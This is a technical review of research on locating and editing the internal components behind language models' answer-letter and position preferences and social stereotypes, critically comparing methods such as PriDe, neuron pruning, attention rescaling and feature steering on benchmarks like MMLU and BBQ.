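A language model can favour part of its input because of its label or position, regardless of content. In multiple choice, it may pick "A" too often. With a long input, it may use evidence near the start or end but overlook the same evidence in the middle. Several teams have traced these preferences to components inside a model and then changed those components. A strong alternative is to reorder the options and compare the answers, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

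### Separating the letter from the position

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 language models on three benchmarks. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with all the correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5 scored 67.2% with the original order, but it scored lower than LLaMA-30B when all the correct answers were at A.

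Letter and position normally go together, since B always labels the second option. To separate them, the team shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C. They also removed the letters and had the model give the option itself. They measured the imbalance between letters as

$$RStd=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

where *k* is the number of options, *r*<sub>i</sub> is the percentage the model gets right among questions whose correct answer is at letter *i*, and *r̄* is the average of these percentages. A model without a preference should score close to zero. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

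| Format | MMLU imbalance | MMLU accuracy | ARC imbalance | ARC accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| Instruction to treat the options fairly | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the imbalance, but removing them nearly eliminated it. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have preferred certain letters more than certain positions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because removing the letters also means the model has to write out the whole option.

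LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, by contrast, still clearly preferred certain positions when there were no letters. Removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance for two LLaMA-2 models on MMLU and ARC, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had been partly cancelling each other out. Models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, also favoured different letters, so the frequency of each letter in the training data can't be the whole cause.

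Removing the letters is not a good general repair, since it lowered the accuracy of most models.

### Correcting the answers from outside

The most direct correction is to ask the question with the options in every order and take the option the model chooses most often. With four options, this requires 24 runs. A version that needs only four runs rotates the options so that each one has each letter once, then averages the probabilities. Both versions should cancel preferences for letters and for positions, so they can be used without knowing which preference a model has.

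Zheng and colleagues also designed a correction, called PriDe, that reorders only a few questions. It treats the probability that a model gives to a letter *d*<sub>i</sub> as the product of a fixed preference for that letter and the model's belief in the option *o* that the letter labels:

$$P_{obs}(d_i)\propto P_{prior}(d_i)\,P_{belief}(o)$$

Over a full rotation, each letter labels every option once. If we average the logarithms of a letter's probabilities over these orders, the beliefs contribute the same amount to every letter, and any remaining difference between letters is the preference:

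$$P_{prior}(d_i)=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{I}}\log P_{obs}(d_i\mid I)\Big)$$

Here 𝓘 is the set of orders, and softmax turns the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. PriDe averages the preferences found on the reordered questions, then divides the model's probabilities on all the other questions by this average.

Suppose a model would give the right option 60% and a wrong one 40% on their merits, but has a 70% preference for A over B. With the right option at A, the model gives A about 78%. With the right option at B, it still gives A about 61%, so it answers wrongly. Averaging each letter's log probabilities over the two orders, then converting back to probabilities and rescaling, recovers the preference of 70% to 30%. To correct the wrong answer, 61% is divided by 70% and 39% by 30%. After rescaling, A has 40% and B has 60%, so the model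 picks the right option.

The method does not require the correct answers. Reordering the options in 5% of a set of four-option questions takes 15% more runs than asking each question once. Averaged over the 20 models, the method reduced the imbalance and raised accuracy more than full reordering or rotation did with the same small number of extra runs. It mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and it corrected more answers than it made wrong. Preferences estimated on one subject also carried over to others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

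PriDe in effect explains the model, since it estimates how strongly the model prefers each letter. Zheng and colleagues checked that these estimates matched the imbalance they had measured separately, and the repair follows directly from the estimates. To improve on PriDe, a repair based on a model's internal components would have to use less computation, be more accurate or better preserve the model's other abilities.

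### Editing GPT-2's preference for "A"

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) studied the four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. When the correct answer was not A, the second-largest model chose A at least 97.6% of the time on each of five datasets.

One of these datasets shows that the multiple-choice format itself causes errors. GPT-2 can usually complete "Afterwards Lisa and Rachel went to the garden, and Lisa gave a bone to" with "Rachel". When Li and Gao turned such sentences into questions with "Lisa" at A and "Rachel" at B, the second-largest GPT-2 model chose A every time.

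To find the source, they used the logit lens, which converts the output of an intermediate component into scores for the next word. They applied it as follows:

1. They compared the scores that each layer's feed-forward block gave to "A" and to the correct letter. (A feed-forward block, unlike attention, processes each token separately.) The blocks that most favoured "A" were close to the end of the network.
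2. They split the output of those blocks into value vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that the block adds together in different amounts for different inputs.
3. They took the ten vectors that contributed most and kept those that favoured "A" over the correct letter by more than 4 points.

In the second-largest model, this procedure picked out vector 1541 of layer 34 on every dataset. The words this vector promoted most included "A", "An" and "Aires", which is consistent with it raising the score of "A".

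Li and Gao then edited the vectors. In the formula below, *W*<sub>U</sub>[A] is the list of numbers that the model uses to compute the score of "A", and *W*<sub>U</sub>[B/C/D/E] is the corresponding list for another letter:

$$v\leftarrow v-W_U[\text{A}]+8\,W_U[\text{B/C/D/E}]$$

After the edit to vector 1541, the model answered 96.7% of the held-out ARC questions and all of the held-out CommonsenseQA questions correctly.

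These figures are much less impressive than they look. The team tested the edits only on questions that the model had wrongly answered with "A", so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. More seriously, the edit seems to have used the correct answers. Elsewhere, the paper uses "B/C/D/E" to mean the correct letter for each question, and GPT-2 can't plausibly know the answers to nearly all of these science questions. If the edit had only removed the preference for "A", we would expect accuracy closer to that of guessing among the other three letters, or about a third on ARC.

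The gain came largely from adding a letter rather than subtracting "A", and changing the strength of the edit gives further evidence of this. For GPT-2 Medium, the second-smallest model, reducing the added letter's weight from 8 to 6 lowered accuracy on held-out CommonsenseQA questions from 27.5% to 2.2%.

A separate edit swapped the attention that certain heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) placed on "A" with the attention they placed on the correct letter. This edit mostly failed, even though it requires knowing the correct answer. For GPT-2 Medium, it corrected 90.7% of the held-out questions about names but only 1.3% of those from CommonsenseQA. For the largest model, it corrected almost none.

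The main experiments do not edit randomly chosen vectors as a control, though some results suggest that doing so would have been informative. In the smallest model, editing a vector that the search flagged in only half of the cases gave 100% accuracy on every dataset, while editing one flagged in 61.8% of cases gave accuracy as low as 44.2%. How often the search linked a vector to the fault therefore did not predict how well editing it would work.

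Li and Gao's search may well have found components that favour "A". But their edit needs the correct answer to each question, so it can't be used on new questions. The experiments don't show what would happen if the edit only removed the preference, and they don't compare it with reordering the options. With one worked example and no edit, the models' average accuracies ranged from 23% to 47%.

### Pruning the output layer

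*Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by locating the fault with separate questions, the only ones for which it uses the correct answers. It tests Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Bloomz-7B, all now old models.

For each of 32 questions, they ran the model on different orders of the options. They then took the model's internal state *z* before its output layer and subtracted the average over the orders it answered correctly from the average over those it got wrong:

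$$b=\bar z_{wrong}-\bar z_{right}$$

The question and the options are the same in both groups, so the difference should mainly reflect the effect of the order. They averaged *b* over the questions and scored each row *i* of the output layer's weights *W*, which turn the internal state into scores for every word *j* in the vocabulary:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_j b_i W_{ij}$$

They set the highest-scoring rows to zero, using 32 rows for Llama-3 and Mistral and 128 for Bloomz. This removes a small part of the model only once, so later questions need no extra runs.

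The score sums a row's effects on the whole vocabulary, not just on the option letters. A row could therefore score highly because it affects thousands of irrelevant words, so the repair is less closely tied to the diagnosis than it appears.

Choi and colleagues also tried a repair that doesn't use the model's internals. They added "I don't know" as an extra option, then took the most probable of the original options. The table gives percentage accuracy on ARC. In the first four columns of results, the answer is the letter with the highest probability. In the last column, the unmodified model writes an answer and the team matches it to the option that shares the most words with it.

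| Model | Unmodified | Pruned | "I don't know" added | Both | Unmodified, written answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3 | 56.7 | 60.7 | 65.3 | 65.7 |
| Bloomz-7B | 43.9 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 41.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 55.2 |

Pruning helped Llama-3 and Bloomz but not Mistral, and the extra option helped all three models more than pruning did.

The last column casts doubt on the largest gain. Llama-3 rose by 13 points with both repairs, but the unmodified model did slightly better still when the team read its written answer. The same is true of the preference itself, which Choi and colleagues measure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often each letter is correct (*p*<sub>i</sub>) and how often the model chooses it (*q*<sub>i</sub>):

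$$CKLD=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For Llama-3 on ARC, the measured bias was 0.494 before the repairs and 0.124 after both, but only 0.007 when the unmodified model wrote its answers. Much of the bias apparently came from reading the answer from the probability of a single letter. This doesn't hold for every model, since Mistral did much worse with written answers.

The gain from adding an option may not depend much on the option's meaning either. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, Llama-3 scored 41.8% unmodified and 48.3% with pruning and an added "I don't know" option. With "I know the answer" as the extra option, it still scored 45.6%. But the same option reduced Mistral's accuracy from 46.4% to 9.7%.

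Pruning between 8 and 128 rows improved on the unmodified Llama-3, and the difference *b* worked about as well when it came from another dataset. Choi and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that they had found a general preference. We would also expect this result if the choice of rows did not matter much. Pruning random rows could have distinguished these explanations, but the main experiments do not include it.

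Voting over every order of the options raised the accuracy of all four models the team tried it on, including Claude 3 Sonnet. The team presents this as evidence that the preference exists, and its main comparisons don't compare pruning with voting or PriDe. They do include step-by-step reasoning. On ARC, Llama-3 scored 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning alone, 65.3% with both repairs, and 69.2% with all three.

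Pruning can also harm other abilities. *ICLR 2025 Bias Node Pruning Rebuttals*, a set of informal replies to reviewers, reports that pruning 32 rows of Llama-3 lowered a standard score for text summaries from 13.8 to 11.5. Correcting the answers from outside the model can't cause this kind of damage because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Subtracting position from attention

With long inputs, the preference is for a position in the text rather than a letter. In the usual test, a model receives a question and 10 or 20 documents, only one of which contains the answer. Accuracy is highest when that document is near the start or end, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle".

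Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, looked for the cause in the attention of Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. On average, the model paid more attention to documents near the beginning and end of the sequence than to those in the middle, even when the researchers shuffled the documents. They then examined wrong answers to questions whose relevant document was in the middle. In 74% of these cases, the document most similar to the model's answer was among the half that received the most attention.

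This is only a correlation, but the documents in the middle were not invisible to the model. A document at the tenth position received noticeably more attention when it contained the answer. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treated attention as the sum of a document's relevance and a bonus for its position *k*:

$$\text{Attn}(x,k)=\text{rel}(x)+\text{bias}(k)+\varepsilon$$

where *ε* is noise. If this is right, the difference in attention between two documents should be similar wherever they are placed. The rank correlation between such differences at different positions was 0.76, so the formula is a decent approximation.

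To remove the bonus, they put the same meaningless document at each position and subtracted the attention it received:

$$\text{rel}(x)\approx\text{Attn}(x,k)-\text{Attn}(x_{dummy},k)$$

The approximation leaves out a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of documents. The idea is similar to PriDe, which also estimates and removes a preference unrelated to the content.

The subtraction made attention a much better indicator of relevance. When the relevant document was in the middle of 20, ordinary attention ranked it among the top three in 21% of cases, compared with 15% by chance. Corrected attention did so in 68% of cases. A more common method, asking the model how likely each document was to lead to the question, did so in 58%.

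To correct the position bias, the team rescaled the model's attention so that each document's share depended on its estimated relevance. They tested Vicuna and another 7-billion-parameter model on two question sets. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the relevant document was in the middle, and improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and position.

This connects explanation to repair more convincingly than either multiple-choice study does. The corrected scores passed a test that random scores would fail, and the change to the model follows directly from them. The main experiments lack a control that rescales attention by the same amounts but assigns those amounts to random documents. This control is worth running because Xi and colleagues found that random noise could replace some learned attention weights without harm.

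A simpler alternative, moving the documents that seem most relevant to the start or end of the input, also helped when the relevant document had been in the middle. Adding the attention correction to one such method, LongLLMLingua, consistently gave the best results, so the correction provided a benefit beyond that of reordering.

The correction needs roughly one extra run of the model for each document position. With 20 documents, a similar amount of compute might be enough to run the model on many document orders and vote on the answers, but the main experiments don't include this comparison.

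### Scaling one channel

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, looked for the origin of the uneven attention. Language models usually receive each token's position explicitly. But they can also infer it, because each token can attend only to earlier tokens, and a token near the start has fewer tokens before it.

To test whether this second source matters, they had Mistral-7B find the value for a given key in a list of 50 random keys and values. In the early layers only, they stopped the tokens of the wanted pair from attending to nearly all earlier tokens, so that the pair would resemble the first one in the list. Attention to the pair then rose in later layers, and accuracy improved. They had not changed the later layers, so the earlier layers must have passed on the information.

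Yu and colleagues use the word "channel" for each place in the list of numbers that represents a token at each layer. They searched for channels that track position:

1. They kept channels whose value rose or fell steadily along the input in more than a quarter of the layers.
2. They ranked these by how smoothly the value changed and kept the best ten.
3. They scaled each of the ten in turn and chose the one that worked best on 100 validation examples of the key-value task.

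In Mistral-7B, the chosen channel was number 213. Reducing its value by 0.3 for the tokens of one pair made the model attend more to that pair than to the first pair in the list, even when it did not need that pair.

The repair multiplies the channel by a factor below 1, often zero. It does this only in the middle layers, and only when computing the last token's attention to the rest of the input. In another model, a factor above 1 shifted attention further towards the start and a negative factor shifted it towards the end, as we would expect if the channel carries information about position.

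Yu and colleagues also left out each selection rule in turn. The table gives accuracy on questions with 20 documents, averaged over five positions of the relevant document.

| Version | LLaMA-2-7B | Vicuna-13B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 31.3 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 59.5 | 56.8 |
| Full method | 40.6 | 52.7 | 34.6 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Without the steady-change rule | 40.6 | 51.8 | 34.6 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
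| Without the smoothness rule | 40.6 | 52.7 | 27.8 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Without the validation examples | 30.1 | 51.8 | 26.5 | 60.9 | 58.3 |

The steady-change rule defines a position channel, but leaving it out affected only one model, and only slightly. Without the validation examples, LLaMA-2 and Gemma lost their entire gains. The internal finding narrowed the search from thousands of channels to ten, but the team often made the decisive choice by trial and error on a similar task. They did not use the same validation examples to pick the best of ten random channels and test it, which would have shown how much of the gain required a channel that tracks position.

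The repair often helped with evidence in the middle or at the end of the input but made the model worse at using evidence at the start. On a key-value task with 140 pairs, LLaMA-2-13B's average score fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. Scores on LongBench, a broader set of long-input tasks, hardly changed for most models, and general knowledge scores on MMLU stayed about the same for the three models tested.

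### Larger and newer models

The case for these internal repairs is weaker for better models. According to the replies to reviewers, pruning changed the accuracy of Llama-3-70B on ARC only from 89.6% to 89.7%. On CommonsenseQA, it raised accuracy from 77.8% to 78.8% but increased the imbalance between letters from 0.003 to 0.013. Llama-3-70B had little letter preference to remove. Pruning had mixed effects on smaller models when the team judged them by their written answers.

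Yu and colleagues likewise note that Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, already found information in long inputs almost perfectly, so their repair might not improve its scores on the usual tests. Those tests mostly require a model to find one fact, and a position preference could still matter when a question requires several.

Research on the preference for letters and positions continues. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how repairs affect the measured preference for certain options, and *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) looks for a position preference in the multiple-choice questions that models write. *SCOPE* (2025) changes the test instead of the model, placing options to counter the model's preference and asking each question five times. It assumes that a model will consistently pick the right option if it has learned the answer and the same wrong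 option if it hasn't. That assumption seems too simple, because a model may switch between two options, and a model that has learned a wrong answer may be just as consistent as one that has learned the right one.

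## Social stereotypes in answers, and editing the neurons and features behind them

Several teams have tried to make answers less stereotyped by finding and changing the responsible components inside the model, much as others tried to remove a preference for "A". They usually measure success on BBQ, the source of the earlier question about two women on a conference panel. BBQ's main score falls when a model stops relying on stereotypes, but it can also fall because the edit has damaged the model.

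### The BBQ benchmark

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions built from 325 handwritten templates. The templates cover stereotypes found in the United States in nine categories, including age, gender, religion and disability, and in two combinations of these categories. Each question describes two people and offers each of them as an answer, along with a third option meaning "unknown".

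In one template, a girl and a boy stay after a math class to talk to the teacher, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" This context is ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown". The clear version adds that the boy found the class too easy while the girl was afraid of failing. Other copies swap the girl and the boy, so the right answer contradicts the stereotype as often as it agrees with it.

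Each template also asks the opposite question, here "Who is good at math?" A model that names the girl both times may be picking the word "girl" whatever the question asks. If it names the girl for "bad" and the boy for "good", it is following the stereotype.

People answered 95.7% of a sample of the questions correctly. Models from 2021 did well in clear contexts but got at most 67.5% right in ambiguous ones. The most capable model, UnifiedQA, gave the stereotyped answer in about 77% of its errors in ambiguous contexts. When asked which of two students had a sloppy room, it named the obese student 80.1% of the time and never named the other. In clear contexts, accuracy was up to 3.4 points lower when the right answer went against a stereotype.

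Parrish and colleagues also ran a partial-input test, giving UnifiedQA the question without the context. The model's accuracy and bias score were almost the same as with ambiguous contexts, so its stereotyped preference did not depend on the context.

### How a damaged model can score well

The score for ambiguous contexts is

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{non-unknown}}}-1\right)$$

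where *n*<sub>biased</sub> is the number of stereotyped answers and *n*<sub>non-unknown</sub> is the number of answers that name either person. Parrish and colleagues included the first factor because a stereotyped answer does more harm the more often it happens. The score runs from −1, when every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it.

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, giving "unknown" for 60, the stereotyped answer for 30 and the other person for 10. Its accuracy is 0.6, so the first factor is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Of the 40 answers that name someone, 30 are stereotyped, so the second factor is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

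| Model's behaviour | Unknown | Stereotyped | Other person | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Says "unknown" more often | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Guesses at random | a third | a third | a third | 0 |
| Always says "unknown" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row the score has halved, but when the model names someone, it still names the stereotyped person three times as often as the other person. It makes fewer unfounded claims, which is an improvement, though the association behind them may be intact. The third row is more troubling because, if every answer is one of the three options, the score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number naming the other person, divided by the number of questions. Any damage that makes the answers more random brings those two numbers closer together and so moves the score toward zero.

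Accuracy separates these cases. In ambiguous contexts, random guessing gives about 33% accuracy, while a successful repair should bring it close to 100%. A model that always answers "unknown" gets every question with a clear context wrong. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) lists four measures that BBQ's designers proposed: an accuracy and a bias score for each kind of context.

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) shows why the clear contexts matter. The debiasing method ReGiFT reduced the size of Llama-3.1-8B's bias score for race from 0.064 to 0.051, but the model's performance on the race questions in clear contexts fell from 0.936 to 0.821, a large loss for such a small change.

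### Scoring neurons by the gap between two answers

To find neurons that contribute to stereotypes, *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) introduced integrated gap gradients, a version of the integrated gradients that Sundararajan and colleagues designed for inputs. It then set the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted the method from older models that fill in masked words to current models that follow instructions. Their version works as follows:

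1. It takes two sentences that differ in the group they mention, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men.
2. It blanks out the group and asks the model to fill in the missing word.
3. It subtracts the probability of the less stereotyped word, "Men", from that of the more stereotyped one, "Women". The difference is the gap.
4. It raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the gap is to that neuron.
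5. It combines the results over all sentence pairs and selects the 500 neurons with the highest scores.

For a neuron with activation *w*, the score on one prompt *x* is

$$IG^2(w)=\frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\big[P_x(d_1\mid\tfrac{k}{m}w)-P_x(d_2\mid\tfrac{k}{m}w)\big]}{\partial w}$$

where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the two words and *m* is the number of steps. If the gap is 0.40 with the neuron at its actual value and 0.25 with it at zero, the score is about 0.15. In the formula only one neuron changes while the others stay as they are, so the score approximates how far the gap would shrink if someone silenced that neuron alone. The method is therefore close to deleting one word at a time from a question.

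This gives the scores a sound basis for single neurons, but the effect of silencing 500 neurons together may not equal the sum of their individual effects. A neuron could also score highly because it favours the word "women" in any sentence, whether or not a stereotype is involved. BBQ's pairs of opposite questions help guard against this second problem during testing.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, raise two further objections. In a deep model, later layers transform a neuron's output so much that editing an early neuron may hardly affect the answer. The gap also compares only two groups at a time. They instead score the inputs to the model's last layer, and replace the gap with a measure of how unevenly the model spreads its probability over any number of groups:

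$$\text{Forward-IG}(h)=\bar h\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\big[H(p(d_i\mid\alpha\bar h))\big]^{-1}}{\partial h}\,d\alpha$$

Here *h̄* is the neuron's original value, *α* is the fraction of that value, *p* is the distribution over the groups *d*<sub>i</sub>, and *H* is its entropy. For two groups, 1/*H* is 1.44 when the split is 50% each and 3.08 when it is 90% and 10%. The method holds the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value so that the model assigns each group about the same probability on prompts such as "The gender of this sensitive person is". This differs from BBQ's aim, because a model that names the girl half the time and the boy half the time is still wrong on BBQ whenever the answer is "unknown".

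### Silencing 500 neurons

Gamboa and colleagues silenced their 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B, and tested three models on BBQ in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They tried a second method, which looks for neurons active mainly for one kind of biased text. The table gives the bias scores and the models' accuracy on general knowledge tests in the same languages.

| Model | Score, unedited | Score, second method | Score, gap gradients | Knowledge, unedited (%) | Knowledge, gap gradients (%) |
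| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0 | 39.5 |

Llama's score fell the most, but it also lost almost a fifth of its correct answers on the knowledge tests. An edit this damaging could easily make answers to ambiguous questions more random. Olmo provides better evidence that the neurons are related to stereotypes, because its score fell by about a quarter while its results on the knowledge tests barely dropped.

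The paper and its appendices report no control run that silences random neurons, and no accuracy in clear contexts. The second method partly substitutes for the random control. In Llama it picked an average of 747 neurons for each kind of stereotype, but silencing them had much less effect than silencing those found by gap gradients. So the large drop does not come from silencing any few hundred neurons. However, most of the neurons that gap gradients found in Llama are in the last two layers, where a change has a short path to the output, so a fairer control would silence random neurons in the same layers.

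The scoring method also makes a large drop more likely. The team averaged over the 150 stereotypes on which each model was most biased before the edit, giving the strongest ones the most weight. Because these stereotypes were selected for their extreme scores, almost any disturbance is likely to lower the average. The baseline of 0.47 is also far from typical. In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Llama-3.1-8B's scores for ambiguous questions are only about 0.03 from zero for gender and 0.06 for race.

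Llama's score in Filipino fell from 0.34 to 0.00 in all five runs. The model may have learned nothing new and answered "unknown" every time, or it may have picked the same letter for every question. Accuracy figures for both kinds of context would have settled this.

Gamboa and colleagues also compared the neurons they found for each language. In Llama, English and Chinese shared 30.6% of their neurons, while Chinese and Filipino shared 12%. They suggest that models represent stereotypes differently in languages with less training text. But the Filipino sentences used to find the neurons covered only gender and sexual orientation, while those in the other languages covered seven kinds of stereotype. This difference alone could have lowered the overlap.

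Neurons for different kinds of stereotype overlapped more, with up to 80.8% in common. In Llama, the neurons for disability stereotypes overlapped least with the rest and were more often in early layers. Silencing neurons to reduce one kind of stereotype will therefore often affect others, and how much depends on the pair.

### Comparing chosen neurons with random ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, ran the missing kind of control, though they looked for neurons with the opposite role, which help a model avoid a stereotyped answer. For each BBQ category, they collected ten ambiguous questions that the model answered with a stereotype and ten that it didn't. They then chose neurons whose effects were similar within each group but different between the groups. In this study, a neuron is one column of the weights that an attention layer applies to its input.

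They switched off these neurons, then did the same with several other selections and compared the damage. The table gives accuracy in ambiguous contexts, averaged over six categories.

| Neurons switched off | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| Random, from the same layers and matrices | 63.0 | 59.9 |
| Those with the largest weights | 60.9 | 34.9 |
| Those responding most to biased questions | 12.2 | 12.0 |
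| Those differing most between the two groups | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Those chosen by the full method | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Editing random neurons lowered each model's accuracy by about seven points, so edits have some effect whichever neurons they target. But general damage can't explain the effect of editing the chosen neurons. Random guessing would get a third of these questions right, but the edited models got far fewer and had almost stopped choosing "unknown".

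It is less certain that they had become more stereotyped. Naming anyone lowers accuracy, even if that person goes against the stereotype, so the neurons may support the ability to say "I can't tell" in general. The team also tuned the selection on other BBQ questions to cause the largest possible drop in accuracy while keeping at least 90% of the outputs valid. The comparison between selections is still informative, and simply taking the neurons that differed most between the two groups worked nearly as well as the full method.

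For the repair, they trained only these neurons, using BBQ questions. They report fairer answers with little loss of general ability, and they use clear contexts to check that the model hasn't just learned to decline to answer. Training on BBQ should improve BBQ scores whichever neurons change. Training an equal number of random neurons on the same questions would help show whether the location matters.

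### Steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet

One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026), so silencing it can have side effects. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts into features that are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether adjusting such features could reduce stereotypes in Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model.

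The team selected 29 features whose labels mostly concerned social bias, neutrality or politics. They steered the model by adding a constant amount of a feature to its internal state, with a steering factor between −20 and 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical questions remained fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. At a factor of 12 on a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness", the model responded to an unfinished sentence about a nurse with remarks about elementary school teachers.

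Even within the safe range, a feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender score on BBQ by 10% and the age score by 13%. A developer reading the label would probably have expected the gender score to fall and would have had no reason to check age. The team labelled features by the text that activates them, and a feature's effect on the output may not match that text.

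The team also measured political opinions. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of answers opposing immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by 3.9%.

Two features worked better. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the overall BBQ score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with little change in BBQ accuracy. "Neutrality and impartiality" also lowered the scores in all nine categories, but Durmus and colleagues (2024) show in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* that it reduced BBQ accuracy too. If the feature had only made the model say "unknown" when the text gave no answer, accuracy should have risen. The drop suggests the model also declined to answer some clear questions, or its answers became more erratic.

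"Multiple perspectives" is the better example of a repair based on an internal explanation, since a developer could reasonably have picked it by its label. But the team tried 29 features, and Anthropic describes the accuracy estimates as noisy because they came from only ten samples per question. The study did not include steering by the same amount in random directions, though its list contained a feature for Asian food that could have served as a rough control for whether almost any steering changes the scores.

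### Evening out attention

Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, looked for stereotypes in attention instead. They removed the "unknown" option, so the model has to choose between two people. In one of their prompts, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. For each prompt *i*, they divide the probability of the more likely person by that of the other to get a ratio *b*<sub>i</sub>, and average over *N* prompts:

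$$EBS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{1-b_i}$$

A model that gives the grandfather 60% and the grandson 20% has a ratio of 3 and scores 0.14 on that prompt. It would score 1, the best possible result, if the two probabilities were equal.

The method finds the three layers where attention from the last word of the prompt to the more likely person is highest. It then reduces that attention, trying up to 11 strengths per layer and keeping the one that brings the ratio closest to 1. Across the datasets, the average score rose by 0.313 for GPT-J (2021) and by 0.127 for Llama 3. In GPT-J, changing these layers worked better than changing three random layers.

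It is less clear what the layers contain. Adiga and colleagues first ranked them by the difference in attention between the two people, which would be the more natural sign of a preference, but ranking them by attention to the more likely person alone worked better. So these may just be the layers through which a model retrieves whichever answer it is about to give, stereotyped or not.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because the search optimises the same ratio that the score measures, separately for each prompt. The method requires both candidates and their probabilities, and anyone with that information could get a perfect score by setting the two probabilities equal, without changing the model.

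After the edit, GPT-J switched to the other person in 26% of prompts about religion and 83% of those combining race and social class. Without evidence, naming the grandson is no more justified than naming the grandfather. When the context makes the answer clear, the same search would weaken a correct answer, so someone would first have to decide which questions have no answer.

### Keeping knowledge about groups

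A model sometimes needs to know about social groups, for example to recognise that a name is usually a woman's. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether researchers can remove stereotypes while leaving this knowledge in place. They had Gemma-2-9B label each item in lists of names and professions with a gender, a race or a level of education.

Labelling names tests knowledge because the names have known labels, while labelling professions by gender or race tests stereotypes because being an engineer, for example, determines neither. The team measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels and an even split. For education, they compared the labels with US employment statistics.

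They chose sparse autoencoder features either by their estimated effect on the model's output or by how strongly their activity correlated with a group, and then set those features to zero.

| Stereotype | How the features were chosen | Change in bias | Change in name accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender of professions | Effect on output | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race of professions | Effect on output | −34.2% | −2.1% |
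| Education of professions | Effect on output | +75.5% | – |
| Education of professions | Correlation | −30.7% | – |

The result for race is encouraging. The name test is a sensible safeguard, because a model that labelled everything at random would have no measurable bias but would fail to recognise names. But while racial bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs, it rose slightly for janitors and carpenters. Gender bias didn't change for most professions.

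Small differences in the choice of features could reverse the effect. Removing only the features that both methods selected increased racial bias by over 95% in some cases. For education, removing the features with the greatest effect on the output made the model label nearly everyone, including all teachers, as having a bachelor's degree.

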